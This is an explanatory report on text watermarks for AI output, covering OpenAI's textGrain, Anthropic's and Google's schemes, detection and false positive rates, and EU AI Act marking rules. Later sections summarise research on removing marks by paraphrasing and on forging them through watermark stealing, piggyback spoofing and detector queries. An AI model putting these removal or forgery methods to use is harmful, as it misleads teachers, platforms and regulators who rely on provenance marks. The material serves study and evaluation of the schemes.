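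OpenAI's fairness concern was about people who use AI as a writing aid. Its research suggested that a watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers. A watermark can do harm even when the detector is right. If someone writes a report and has ChatGPT translate it, the translation carries the watermark, and a reader who treats the mark as a sign of cheating will wrongly conclude that the writer cheated.

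OpenAI was also looking at signed metadata, a cryptographic note attached to the text, which gives no false positives. Even a low false positive rate produces many errors at scale. At one in 10,000, a platform that checked 100 million human-written posts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. But metadata has a worse problem with text, because the note is lost when someone copies the words into an email. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads and screenshots can strip metadata from images. It therefore added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July.

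### OpenAI's textGrain

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI introduced a text watermark called textGrain to comply with the EU's marking rules. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were to start marking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. OpenAI described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch".

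Reports differ on who in the EU is covered. Rijo writes that the rollout covers eligible users on all plans and that OpenAI didn't publish the eligibility criteria. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) that it covers all paid tiers. The difference matters because many students presumably use the free version.

Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but only for some models, and it is off by default. According to OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, they can turn it on for one project or a whole organisation. OpenAI also said it was working with cloud companies that resell its models.

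#### How textGrain chooses a word

The technical report by Xiang Li, Garrett Wen and colleagues describes the design. Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a simple example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model is completing the sentence "The weather today is very …", and "warm" and "cold" each have a 50% chance. The watermark raises the chance of "warm" to 70% under half of the possible keys and lowers it to 30% under the other half. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its 50% chance, but under any particular key one word is more likely than the other.

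Biasing the choice of words uses up some of the model's entropy. If the key shifts an even choice between two words to 70/30, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, a loss of 12%. Gumbel-max sampling uses up all of the entropy, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. In textGrain, the provider sets a limit, β, on the share of the entropy that the key can use at each step. With β at zero there is no watermark. A larger β gives a stronger watermark but less varied answers.

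The full procedure handles a whole vocabulary instead of two words. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, restate it compactly. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into a number of groups, and the software adds up the model's probabilities within each group. The key also fills a table with random scores, with one row per group and $m$ columns, and selects one column at random. The software then decides how strongly each group should be favoured in each column by solving

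$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{b,j} \pi(b,j)\,G(b,j)$$

where $G(b,j)$ is the score of group $b$ in column $j$, and $\pi(b,j)$ is the joint probability of that group and that column. Three conditions limit the solution:

- the probabilities in each row must add up to the group's original probability, so the mark favours no group on average;
- the probabilities in each column must add up to $1/m$, so that every column is equally likely;
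- the choice of column may reveal no more about the next word than the share β of the entropy allows.

Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it moves fixed amounts of probability to wherever they score best. Li's example has two groups and two columns. A solution could put 0.35 on "warm" in column one and 0.15 on "warm" in column two, and the reverse for "cold". If the key selects column one, the chance of "warm" is 0.35 out of 0.5, or 70%. If it selects column two, the chance is 30%. This is the largest shift that a budget of 12% allows.

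The sampler then draws a group using the adjusted probabilities, and a token from that group using the model's own relative probabilities. Both draws use real randomness, so the same prompt can still produce different answers under the same key.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the groups, the table and the selected column at each position. It looks up the score of the group containing the actual token and converts it into a rank $Y$ among random scores, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). It then adds up $-\ln(1-Y)$ over the text. Gumbel-max detection uses the same sum, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. For a 1% false positive rate, the total must exceed about 234 for 200 tokens and about 448 for 400. OpenAI's version scores each run of preceding tokens only the first time it occurs.

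#### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. The psychology figures come from Rijo, and the editing figures and text length come from 樊.

| Text | Length | Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 200 tokens | none | about 80% |
| Psychology | 400 tokens | none | about 95% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | none | 92% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | 10% synonyms | 66% |
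| Editing test | 400 tokens | 25% synonyms | 17% |

The widely quoted fall to 17% therefore applies to passages of about 300 English words, twice as long as those used for the 80% figure. The result would be even lower than 17% for a 200-token passage with a quarter of its words replaced.

In OpenAI's tests, doubling the length of psychology passages from 200 to 400 tokens raised the detection rate from 80% to 95%. The square-root rule predicts about 98% if every passage has an equally strong signal. The measured rate was probably lower because passages differ in entropy, and a text in which the model had few real choices stays hard to detect even when it is long.

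The editing figures also give a rough estimate of how much signal each edit removed. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average watermarked text in this test started about 3.7 standard deviations above chance. Replacing a tenth of the words left about 73% of that, and replacing a quarter left about 37%. We would expect such losses if each token's score depended on that token and the two or three before it. After replacing a quarter of the words, a detector would need about 2,100 tokens, or some 1,600 words, to get back to an 80% detection rate. The watermark might therefore still be detectable in a long report, but usually not in a one-page essay.

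The share of flags that are correct also depends on how much of the checked text is watermarked. Suppose a European university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, and 100 of them are unedited, watermarked ChatGPT output. The detector would flag about 95 of the watermarked essays and about 9 of the other 900, so roughly nine in ten flags would be correct. If the students had replaced a quarter of the words in each watermarked essay, the detector would flag 17 of those essays and the same 9 others, so about a third of the flags would be wrong.

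OpenAI described detection on mathematical text as "substantially lower" and showed the gap in a chart without giving a percentage in the text. As an illustration, if mathematical text had half as much signal per token as psychology text, the detector would catch about 37% of 400-token passages instead of 95%. Rijo reports that the mark also mostly disappears when someone translates or rewords the text, the same weakness OpenAI reported in 2024 for its unreleased scheme.

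Li said the method should work for any language in principle, but Chinese differs so much from English in vocabulary and statistics that settings tuned for English need adjusting. The same may apply in the EU, where most people write in languages other than English. A detection rate measured in one language wouldn't necessarily hold for Finnish or Polish.

OpenAI reported no practically meaningful drop in the benchmark scores of Astra, its frontier model, with the watermark on. It also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID for text. It gave no figures for that comparison, so readers can't tell whether textGrain was better at the same length, entropy loss and false positive rate, or only under conditions that suited it.

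#### What the entropy budget costs

Limiting the key's influence should weaken the evidence it leaves behind. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out by how much for text that people have edited heavily. They assume that only a fraction ε of the tokens still carry the mark, and they write Δ for the probability the model gives to everything except its favourite word. If the model is 90% sure of the next word, Δ is 0.1. When both numbers are small, the text length needed for detection grows in proportion to

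$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\Delta^2}\ \text{ for textGrain}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\Delta}\ \text{ for Gumbel-max}$$

with the best possible detector in each case. Halving the surviving share of the mark quadruples the length for both. But where the model is 90% sure at every step, textGrain needs something like ten times as much text as Gumbel-max, leaving aside constant factors. The difference nearly vanishes in free prose and grows in code, mathematics and factual writing, where detection is already poor.

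Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the fixed number of columns in the table, not to the entropy budget itself. They construct a toy scheme that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not. OpenAI could recover part of the loss by using more columns, but the sampler would need more computation per token.

The comparison also favors Gumbel-max more than practical use would. Gumbel-max's advantage requires a more elaborate detector than the simple sum, and with the simple sum its detection limit is about the same as textGrain's. OpenAI could also improve its detector. When a fixed share of the marked tokens survives, the summed score's chance of missing the watermark falls more slowly with text length than it could. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose counting how many tokens have unusually high scores at several cut-off levels. Their test needs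 the same key and text as OpenAI's, so the company could adopt it without changing the watermark. Their proofs don't yet cover text with repeated phrases.

### Anthropic's worldwide rollout

Anthropic made the broadest commitment of the three and published the fewest numbers. It disclosed its plans in a help-desk article on 10 August 2026, which The Register reported on the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). A fuller explanation followed on 14 August. In *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg took the quiet disclosure as a sign that Anthropic saw watermarking as compliance, not as a new feature. The firm also noted that the mark has no visible label and that users can't turn it off.

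In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces Claude's watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, to his 2022 proposal at OpenAI. Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region, though it may revisit this. OpenAI has decided to mark text only for EU users, which suggests that some form of regional limit is workable.

Anthropic at first promised the mark only for models launched from 2 August 2026, with older ones to follow. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark applies in the Claude apps, Claude Code and the API, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable for six of the older models under some developer configurations.

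Anthropic describes the durability of its watermark qualitatively. It says the mark stays in copied text and "may persist through some editing". The mark may not show up in very short passages, or after heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing, and a complete rewrite removes it. These statements agree with the laboratory evidence but leave out the cases that matter most, those between a few corrections and a total rewrite.

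OpenAI's editing test allows a rough estimate of how well Claude's watermark would survive partial editing. With the four-token window that Google published for SynthID-Text, randomly replacing a tenth of the tokens leaves about 59% of the signal, and replacing a quarter leaves about 24%. If Claude's watermark used the same window and started out as strong as the one in OpenAI's test, a 400-token text would be detected about 45% of the time after the lighter edit and less than 10% of the time after the heavier one. The real figures could be better or worse, since Anthropic hasn't published its window length, its detection threshold or how much entropy Claude's text has.

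Anthropic has published no detection rates, false positive rates or results for edited text. It says internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers, but the evidence it cites is Google's live test and rater study, which used Google's models. That evidence is reasonable for the method in general but weaker for the claim about Claude, whose version of the scheme may have different settings.

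Because these numbers are missing, an organisation with access to the detector can't judge from public information how much weight to give a result, though their absence doesn't show that the mark is weak. Anthropic itself advises caution and describes a detected mark as a signal that is "not fully conclusive".

### Mistral, Meta and Microsoft

On 2 December 2026 the French company Mistral published a watermark called Keyrings and a detector called TextOrca. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes Gumbel-max sampling that draws on several hidden sets of keys, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The detector weights tokens according to their probability, and Mistral has machine-checked proofs for the system. The company reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times stricter than OpenAI's target, and says TextOrca beats existing detectors, including Meta's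 TextSeal detector.

Mistral's summary gives that range without a text length, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 80% and 95%. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a detector score of about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 at 1%, so the text has to be roughly a third to a half longer for the same detection rate. Mistral also publishes open-weight models, and people who run these themselves can leave out Keyrings, as they can any sampling watermark.

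Meta's TextSeal is a published research design with its own tests. Microsoft resells Claude models through its Foundry service, and those models carry Anthropic's mark.

### Promises next to measurements

The table compares the three large deployments as of early December 2026.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | SynthID-Text | textGrain | a version of SynthID-Text |
| Where the mark is on | Gemini app and website | EU users of ChatGPT and Codex; API customers who opt in | all supported models, worldwide |
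| Evidence on quality | ratings of nearly 20 million live responses; rater study | benchmark scores | internal testing without published figures |
| Detection rates for unedited text | published for small open models | 80% at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 | none |
| Detection rates after editing | weakness acknowledged | 17% at 400 tokens after 25% synonyms | none |

OpenAI's claims are the most modest and the best supported. It warned that strong results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use, and it published the numbers behind that warning. Google has the best evidence that watermarking doesn't annoy users, collected from people using the product for their own purposes. Anthropic has the widest coverage, so a checker who found no mark in a text would learn more about whether Claude wrote it than about whether ChatGPT did. How much more depends on the miss rate,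 which Anthropic hasn't published.

### Who can run the detectors

Most people can't check a text for any of these marks. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that the companies tightly control the detectors and keys.

Google announced a checking portal called SynthID Detector in May 2025 and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. People can't use Google's open-source release to check Gemini text without Google's key.

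OpenAI accepts applications to use its text watermark detector from researchers and expert organisations, and decides case by case. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation. OpenAI didn't make it public because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Its checker for images and audio is open to everyone, so the company treats text as harder to check.

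Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, and so can some businesses that have to verify the marks on their own Claude output. A school could qualify, but a teacher acting alone probably couldn't. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date.

OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. Outsiders could then watermark text from other models and measure how well the design works in more languages and after more kinds of editing, but they still couldn't check whether a particular essay came from ChatGPT.

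## What outside researchers can check

Few people outside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can run the companies' detectors, but anyone can run a published watermarking method on an open model and measure how well it works. The results apply to a company's product only if it uses the same method and settings, and no provider has published all of its settings.

### The method and the product

Nemecek and colleagues asked what evidence would settle each of the claims people made about Claude's watermark in August 2026. Outsiders could check some of them on Claude itself. For example, Anthropic had said that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and people who inspected the text and token counts found nothing to contradict this.

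Researchers can check other claims only with access from Anthropic. To find out whether the mark makes Claude's answers worse, they would need answers from the same model with the mark on and off, and Claude's users can't turn it off. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed whether it stops marking where the model has little choice of next word, as a provider might do to protect code. If it does, some of Claude's output carries no mark, and outsiders can't tell how much.

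Claims about keys are harder to check. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text, and Anthropic says its mark can't identify anyone. But a provider that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. The text would look the same either way, so only an auditor with access to the keys could confirm Anthropic's statement, and no institution has that role yet.

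Outside researchers can test more under OpenAI's arrangement. Developers choose whether to turn textGrain on, so a researcher with a developer account should be able to compare answers with and without it. Measuring detection would still require OpenAI's detector.

The lack of access also affects people who want to remove a mark. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that its maker said would remove Claude's watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The stars suggest that many people wanted to remove the mark, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that the tool worked. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) considered the tool but didn't test it separately. The tool's users couldn't tell whether it worked either, because checking would require Anthropic's detector.

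### SynthID-Text on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues tested the method by running Google's open-source code on instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used the two-competitor form, as Google does in Gemini. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a marked answer and an unmarked one from the same random seed, the number that fixes the sampler's random choices. They also generated an unmarked answer from a different seed to show how much two answers to the same question differ without a watermark.

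The researchers decided in advance how large a difference would count as a loss of quality, and every result on prose stayed within those limits. The watermark changed perplexity by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.5% on Llama. A model acting as judge called most pairs a tie. The watermarked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% means no preference.

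The results for code were less clear. Each model made ten attempts at each of 364 programming problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the marked programs passed, against 63.8% of the unmarked ones. The Llama gap is too large to attribute to chance, and its margin of error extends just past the five-point limit the researchers had set, so the test doesn't establish that the mark is harmless to Llama's code. The gap may arise because the method preserves the model's probabilities only on average across keys, so a given key can still lead to slightly worse choices on some problems.

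Detection was much weaker than the providers' publicity might suggest. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 39% of 200-token passages on both models. At 400 tokens it caught 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. For code, the AUROC was 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice of tokens that the key never changed one. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. The method should therefore do little harm to code quality, but it gives teachers almost no help in identifying AI-written code.

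OpenAI's detection rates for textGrain, 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, are far higher than those Nemecek and colleagues found for SynthID-Text. If the scores follow a bell curve, OpenAI's 200-token passages averaged about 3.2 standard deviations above chance, and the SynthID-Text passages about 2.0. Since the average score grows with the square root of passage length, the SynthID-Text passages would have to be about 2.4 times as long to match.

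Part of the gap probably comes from how evenly each model spread probability across possible next words. Milis and colleagues put the same watermark on several models and found it was much weaker in Gemma 3's text than in that of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. They had to raise Gemma's temperature, which evens out these probabilities, to 1.5 to get roughly the same strength. Results for SynthID-Text vary just as widely. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, detected 100% of unedited 300-token passages from two small models at the same 1% rate, though with a one-token window.

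The detectors differ as well. Nemecek and colleagues gave every g-value equal weight, although later tournament rounds carry less evidence than earlier ones. Google also distributes a detector that is trained to weigh the evidence and detects more watermarked text. The two sets of figures can't show which scheme is easier to detect, because the texts and detectors differed as well as the schemes.

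### Why a stated error rate can be wrong

A detection rate is only useful if the false positive rate stated beside it is accurate. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 carry the watermark, and catches 80 of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 900 unmarked texts, it makes 9 false flags, so 80 of its 89 flags (90%) are correct. If the true rate is 5%, it makes 45 false flags, and only 64% of its flags are correct. Someone checking a single text would see the same verdict in both cases.

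Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested whether watermark detectors meet their stated false-positive rates. The usual guarantee is an average over all the keys a provider might draw, but a provider draws one key and keeps using it. In the paper's example, the detector never flags human writing with nine keys in ten, and flags 10% of it with the tenth. The average is the promised 1%, but a provider that drew the bad key would wrongly flag one human text in ten for as long as it used that key.

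Bad keys exist because human texts share common phrases. With a one-token window, the previous word determines the green list, and words such as "the" come before a large share of English words. If a key's green list after "the" includes many common nouns, almost every English text gets a higher score. Counting each repeated pair only once per text doesn't solve this, because the same pairs appear in many different texts.

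The researchers drew 1,000 random keys for each scheme and scored the first 1,000 tokens of thousands of unmarked documents with every key. They called a key bad if it wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of documents when the advertised false positive rate was 1%. On ordinary web text, about one key in ten was bad for the green list and for Gumbel-max. Neither SynthID-Text, scored with the simple average, nor textGrain had any bad keys on that text. Both use four-token windows, and few four-token sequences recur often enough to skew the scores.

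Computer programs are an exception because they repeat long passages such as licence notices. On Python code, about 4% of keys were bad for both schemes, and some textGrain keys wrongly flagged more than twice the advertised share. OpenAI hasn't released its detector, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from the technical report. OpenAI's own key may well be good, but outsiders can't check it.

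#### Calibration on the wrong kind of text

No formula predicts how unmarked text will score on Google's trained detector, so its operator has to score a large sample of unmarked text and set the threshold that only 1% of the sample exceeds. This fits the threshold to the key in use, which solves the problem of bad keys as long as later texts resemble the sample.

Dao and colleagues calibrated the trained detector on 10,000 web passages for each of the 1,000 keys, then tested it on other kinds of writing. The table gives the average share of unmarked texts that each detector wrongly flagged when the advertised rate was 1%. The simple average score has a formula and needs no calibration.

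| Unmarked text | Simple average score | Trained detector, calibrated on web text |
|---|---|---|
| New web text | 0.98% | 1.12% |
| Wikipedia | 0.99% | 0.40% |
| Scientific papers | 0.98% | 2.04% |
| Company emails | 0.98% | 10.69% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.98% | 20.41% |
| US court opinions | 0.99% | 20.76% |
| Python code | 0.97% | 34.12% |

On Python code, all 1,000 keys were bad. Unlucky draws can't explain that, so the trained score itself must run higher on code than on web pages. At a false positive rate of 34%, the detector in the 1,000-text example would wrongly flag about 306 texts. Even if it still caught 80 marked ones, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

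Dao and colleagues suspect that Google and Anthropic use something like the trained detector, but neither company has confirmed it. A provider could also calibrate on code, emails and court opinions, which would fix those cases but not other unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers calibrated on web pages from one year and tested on pages from later years, the trained detector got worse faster than any of the other text detectors.

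#### What the correction costs

For schemes that do have a formula, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. It relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average:

$$\Pr(\text{a key's false positive rate} > r)\ \le\ \frac{\text{average rate over all keys}}{r}$$

If the provider sets the threshold so that the average rate is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000, dividing that by $r$ = 0.5% gives 0.5%, so at most one key in 200 can have a false positive rate above 0.5%. The chance of drawing one of those keys, plus the chance of a false flag with any other key, is at most 1%. The researchers also prove that no looser threshold gives this guarantee for every possible scheme. In their tests, no key was bad at the stricter threshold, on code or anything else.

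On 1,000-token texts, the stricter threshold reduced detection from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green list, from 98.6% to 95.3% for Gumbel-max and from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text with the simple average. The rebuilt textGrain stayed at 99.9%. Detection falls much more on short texts because they contain less evidence. If OpenAI's published passages follow a bell curve, textGrain's detection would fall from 80% to below 20% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to below 50% at 400. At a threshold strict enough to safely support an accusation, the detector would then miss most one-page essays.

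The correction can't help the trained detector, which has no formula to correct. Calibrating it to a false-positive rate of one in 40,000 would take at least 40,000 unmarked passages for each key, and the threshold would still fail on unfamiliar text. A provider could more easily fix part of the problem by testing its own key on many kinds of human writing and publishing the results. Dao and colleagues recommend reporting these rates, but so far no provider has done so.

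### Forged marks

A false flag can also be deliberate. A forger who puts a provider's mark on a defamatory or dangerous text makes the provider look responsible for it. Once people know forgery is possible, a provider or a user can dismiss a genuine mark as forged.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker can forge or remove a watermark without the key. They collected answers from a watermarked model and compared its word choices with those of an unmarked one to estimate which tokens the key favours. A model steered by those estimates could then write new text with the mark. Collecting the answers cost less than $50 at early 2024 prices, and the detector identified more than 80% of the forged texts as watermarked. On long texts, a paraphraser guided by the same estimates removed the mark more than 80% of the time, while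 an ordinary paraphraser almost never did.

The attack worked on green-list schemes, including one with a window of several tokens that researchers had considered safe. In that scheme, only one token in the window, together with the candidate token, determines the colour. An attacker therefore has to learn about pairs of tokens, which recur often enough to learn from in a modest collection of text. There is much more to learn when every token in the window affects the colour. Milis and colleagues tried similar attacks on Meta's TextSeal and could forge most texts when the window had two tokens, but at most 3% when it had three.

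SynthID-Text, as published, and textGrain both use four-token windows, so this line of attack looks much less threatening for the marks now in use. Anthropic hasn't published its window length. Attackers could also collect far more text than an academic team would, and their methods are improving. *DITTO* (2025) describes training a model on a marked model's output until it writes with the same mark. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), Huang, Gong and colleagues trained a rewriter on pairs of marked and unmarked texts. Both methods depend on how much of the mark another model can learn, and in the open-weight experiments, training a model to imitate a mark worked poorly when the window was long. A long window therefore makes a mark harder to steal but easier to remove by editing.

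#### Changing one word

The easiest way to forge a watermarked text is piggyback spoofing, in which the attacker changes a few important words in a genuinely marked text without needing to steal the watermark's rules. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that this works because the watermark tolerates edits, which is a property providers want. In a 200-token text with a four-token window, replacing one token disturbs at most five scores, so a z-score of 4.2 falls only to about 4.1. If the changed word reverses a medical instruction, the detector still attributes the sentence to the provider.

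Feng and colleagues measured how well a detector's score can be used to find such changes. They had a model reverse the sentiment of marked texts in one test and replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens in another. They then tried to identify the altered texts by their lower scores, with 1% of intact texts wrongly flagged. Using SynthID-Text's score, they found at most 13% of the altered texts in any setting, and with the best of the four existing schemes they found up to 23%.

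Their remedy puts two signals into every token. One uses a one-token window and survives editing. The other uses all the preceding text as its window, so a visible change breaks it from that point on. A text with a strong first signal and a weak second one was generated by the model and then altered. This method exposed between 89.5% and 100% of the altered texts, and the detector still recognised 79% to 92% of passages after paraphrasing. However, a text would also be flagged if someone had only corrected a spelling mistake, and a change close to the end is hard to detect because few tokens follow it.

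### Who should be able to run a detector

Most of these problems would be easier to find if anyone could run the detectors. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* that secret keys make independent auditing impossible unless the provider shares access or outsiders trust its word. People whose writing is wrongly flagged by a provider's detector can contest the result only with that provider's tool. A public detector would also help when nobody is trying to cheat, for example in checking whether a personal AI agent wrote an email.

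The standard objection to a public detector is that it would help attackers, as Aaronson said of publishing the key. Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much it helps. They watermarked 1,000 answers of about 360 tokens from Qwen2.5 and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. The table shows how often attacks on TextSeal succeeded with no detector, with a detector that answers only yes or no, and with one that reveals each token's score.

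| Attack on TextSeal | No detector | Yes or no | Score of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing human text | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

A yes-or-no detector gives an attacker little more than a signal to stop. It raised the success rate of rephrasing by 11 points and left the text slightly closer to the original, while forgery stayed near zero. Token scores help much more, letting attackers forge up to 79% of texts when the watermark uses a basic green list. A detector that reports a single probability for the whole text is almost as dangerous, because an attacker can change a word and see how the probability changes.

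This finding conflicts with a request from Nemecek and colleagues. They want providers to release detectors that report scores, because researchers can't measure robustness well from yes-or-no verdicts alone. Providers could meet both needs by giving verdicts to the public and scores to accredited researchers. Pang and colleagues propose adding noise to a public detector's answers, and they found that this counteracted forgery. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries but haven't tested it.

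A provider could let outside researchers check for a watermark by publishing half of it. This has been tested with TextSeal, which switches at random between two keys, so a provider could release one and keep the other. An attacker who uses the public detector changes only the public half of the signal, and the provider, which has both keys, can see that the halves no longer match. The public detector has weaker evidence because it uses only half the signal. It missed 9% of unaltered marked texts, while the detector with both keys missed 1.7%.

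The check for mismatched halves catches crude attacks better than careful ones. Attackers who saw every token's public score and stopped before the imbalance grew too large fooled the public detector with almost every forgery, and up to 45% of the forgeries also escaped the provider's private checks. Milis and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but bounded, and the evidence supports this conclusion for public detectors that give only verdicts.

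Even when the private check catches a forged text, the public detector wrongly gives a positive result. Readers learn of the forgery only if the provider examines the case and discloses what it finds, so the provider would still settle the disputes that matter most. *DHMark* (2026) separates public detection, which lets anyone run the test, from public verifiability, which also keeps outsiders from creating valid marks. Even its verifiable scheme can support only the claim that a text contains evidence the provider authorised, and it doesn't establish whether someone has changed the rest of the document.

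## How much AI text carries a mark

Even a detector that anyone could use would find no watermark in text that no provider had marked. European Union law now requires most companies that offer AI writing tools to mark the output, but nobody has to mark text that a person generates at home with a downloaded model. Elsewhere, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to mark their output.

### The marking duty in EU law

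Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers providers, meaning those who offer an AI system under their own name. They must mark any text, images, audio or video the system generates in a machine-readable form and make this output detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Nobody has to go back and mark text generated before August.

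The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their output there. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU isn't enough on its own. An American chatbot company with European customers has to mark what its system writes for them, but it probably doesn't have to mark an email that a customer in Ohio writes with the chatbot and happens to send to Paris. OpenAI's decision to mark ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU may therefore comply with the Act. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

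The Act also requires the marking method to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and lets providers take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. On a plain reading, the feasibility limit softens these four standards but not the duty to mark. On that reading, a provider can't leave essays unmarked because text watermarks are weak, but it can defend a weak watermark if nobody has a better one. Faegre Drinker notes that cost alone is no excuse.

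The law sets no minimum detection rate, so OpenAI's watermark may well comply even though it is weak after editing. A much weaker watermark may also comply if its provider can argue that the method is close to the state of the art. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that common benchmarks don't exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, will then decide case by case whether those tests are good enough.

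### Text that needs no mark

The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, such as fixing grammar and spelling. Faegre Drinker reports that the final guidelines added translation to this exemption, but that summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. Companies can also leave out the mark when the output stays inside a closed business system with safeguards against misuse. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists short outputs and source code among the other exemptions.

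Exempting code makes little difference, since detectors barely beat chance on programs even when the model marks them. The exemption for translation matters more, and in principle it addresses OpenAI's 2024 concern about non-native English speakers. But a general chatbot uses the same sampler for translations and essays, so it will mark both unless the provider builds a way to tell the tasks apart.

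A dedicated translation service can lawfully leave its output unmarked. If someone translates a marked essay with such a service, the translation will probably lose most of the original mark and won't get a new one, even though every company involved has followed the rules.

A company that rewords whole essays for customers in the EU has to mark the result, because a substantial rewrite doesn't count as standard editing. If commercial rewriters obeyed the law, a reworded essay would carry the rewriter's mark in place of the original one. How many of these companies will comply depends on enforcement, which has barely begun.

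### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a company can show that it complies. The final text appeared on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is adequate. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and regulators can still investigate whether a signatory does what it promised.

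The Code requires two layers of marking for most content, a signed metadata record and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text inside a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file can carry metadata, so it needs both. Providers may also keep logs of what their systems write, but logs can't replace the watermark.

The watermark is required for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Shorter passages are exempt as "very short text". Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 tokens because they judged that current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall.

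That judgement is generous, since the SynthID-Text detector that Nemecek and colleagues ran missed most passages of that length. Still, moving the threshold wouldn't much change how much text carries a mark. A sampler marks each token as it generates it, before the answer's length is known, so a provider that marks long answers will normally mark short ones too, even though the detector will miss the mark in most of them.

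Signatories must test their watermarks against word substitution, paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate removal. The Code requires them to meet "intended performance levels" but gives no number for these, and it again limits the duty to what is technically feasible. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools for removing marks.

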